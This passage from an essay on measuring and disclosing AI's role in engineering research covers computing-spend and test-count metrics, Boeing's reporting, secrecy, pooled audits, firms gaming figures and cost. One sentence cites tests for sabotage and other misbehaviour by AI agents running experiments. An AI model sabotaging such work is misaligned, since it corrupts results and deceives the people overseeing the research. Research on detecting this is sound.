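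The financial metrics carry over less well. At an AI company, a rising share of spending on computing may indicate that machines are taking over research. A rocket company also spends heavily on test stands and factories, so its accounts would need to list computing separately. Computing time could also mislead, because a surrogate model may replace thousands of hours of simulation while taking very little time to run. The more successful the model is, the smaller AI's share of the computing could look. Chan and colleagues' tests for sabotage and other misbehaviour may become important wherever AI agents run experiments, but they provide little evidence of who or what improved an engine.

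Boeing has shown that this kind of reporting is possible. It published how many wings it tested, how many times more simulations it ran, and how much its computing capacity had grown (in unspecified "units"), without revealing the shape of any wing.

### Objections to reporting

The most serious objection is that companies need secrecy. Even without drawings, competitors could infer from a sudden rise in the number of tests that an engine is in trouble. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's part in important decisions as highly sensitive, because it could reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that companies report such figures confidentially to auditors or governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

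A pooled total could show how often tests per design fall at companies with and without AI tools, which would help replace guessed likelihood ratios with measured ones, but it can't show whether AI helped with one particular engine. Pooling also works poorly in a small industry. If only two companies make a type of engine, each can subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. Publishing after a delay of two or three years would help, since old test counts are less useful to a competitor but still useful for working out what caused an advance. Military projects will probably remain hard to judge. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan note that simulation is less publicly documented for them than for airliners.

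Secrecy also means that no company wants to be the first to disclose its use of AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this a collective action problem in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and suggest industry commitments or agreements arranged by governments. They consider it "far less reliable" for outsiders to infer the use of AI from indirect signals. The table of indicators relies on such signals, so the same caution applies to it, although they also recommend combining several imperfect signals when no single one is good enough.

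Another objection is that firms will game the metrics. A company that wants a low number of tests per design could count ten engine firings as one test campaign, or approve designs early and fix the faults later. Companies that sell AI would be tempted to exaggerate its role in decisions, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate it to protect their reputations. Fixed definitions would help, as would publishing measures that are hard to game together. For example, approving designs too early reduces tests per design but increases faults after approval. An auditor could also compare a sample of the published figures with the original test logs. These safeguards would not stop a determined fraud, but they would make subtle exaggeration harder than it is in a press release.

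Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the simpler metrics. Companies already keep staff records, and engineers need test logs for their own work. Chan and colleagues suggest adding questions about AI to the approval process for major decisions, which would take a few minutes per decision. Tracking how people spend their time is harder because it requires new software and raises privacy concerns. Experiments with separate teams are the most expensive because the teams duplicate each other's work. A company could limit them to a few small parts each year and rely on its ordinary records for the rest.
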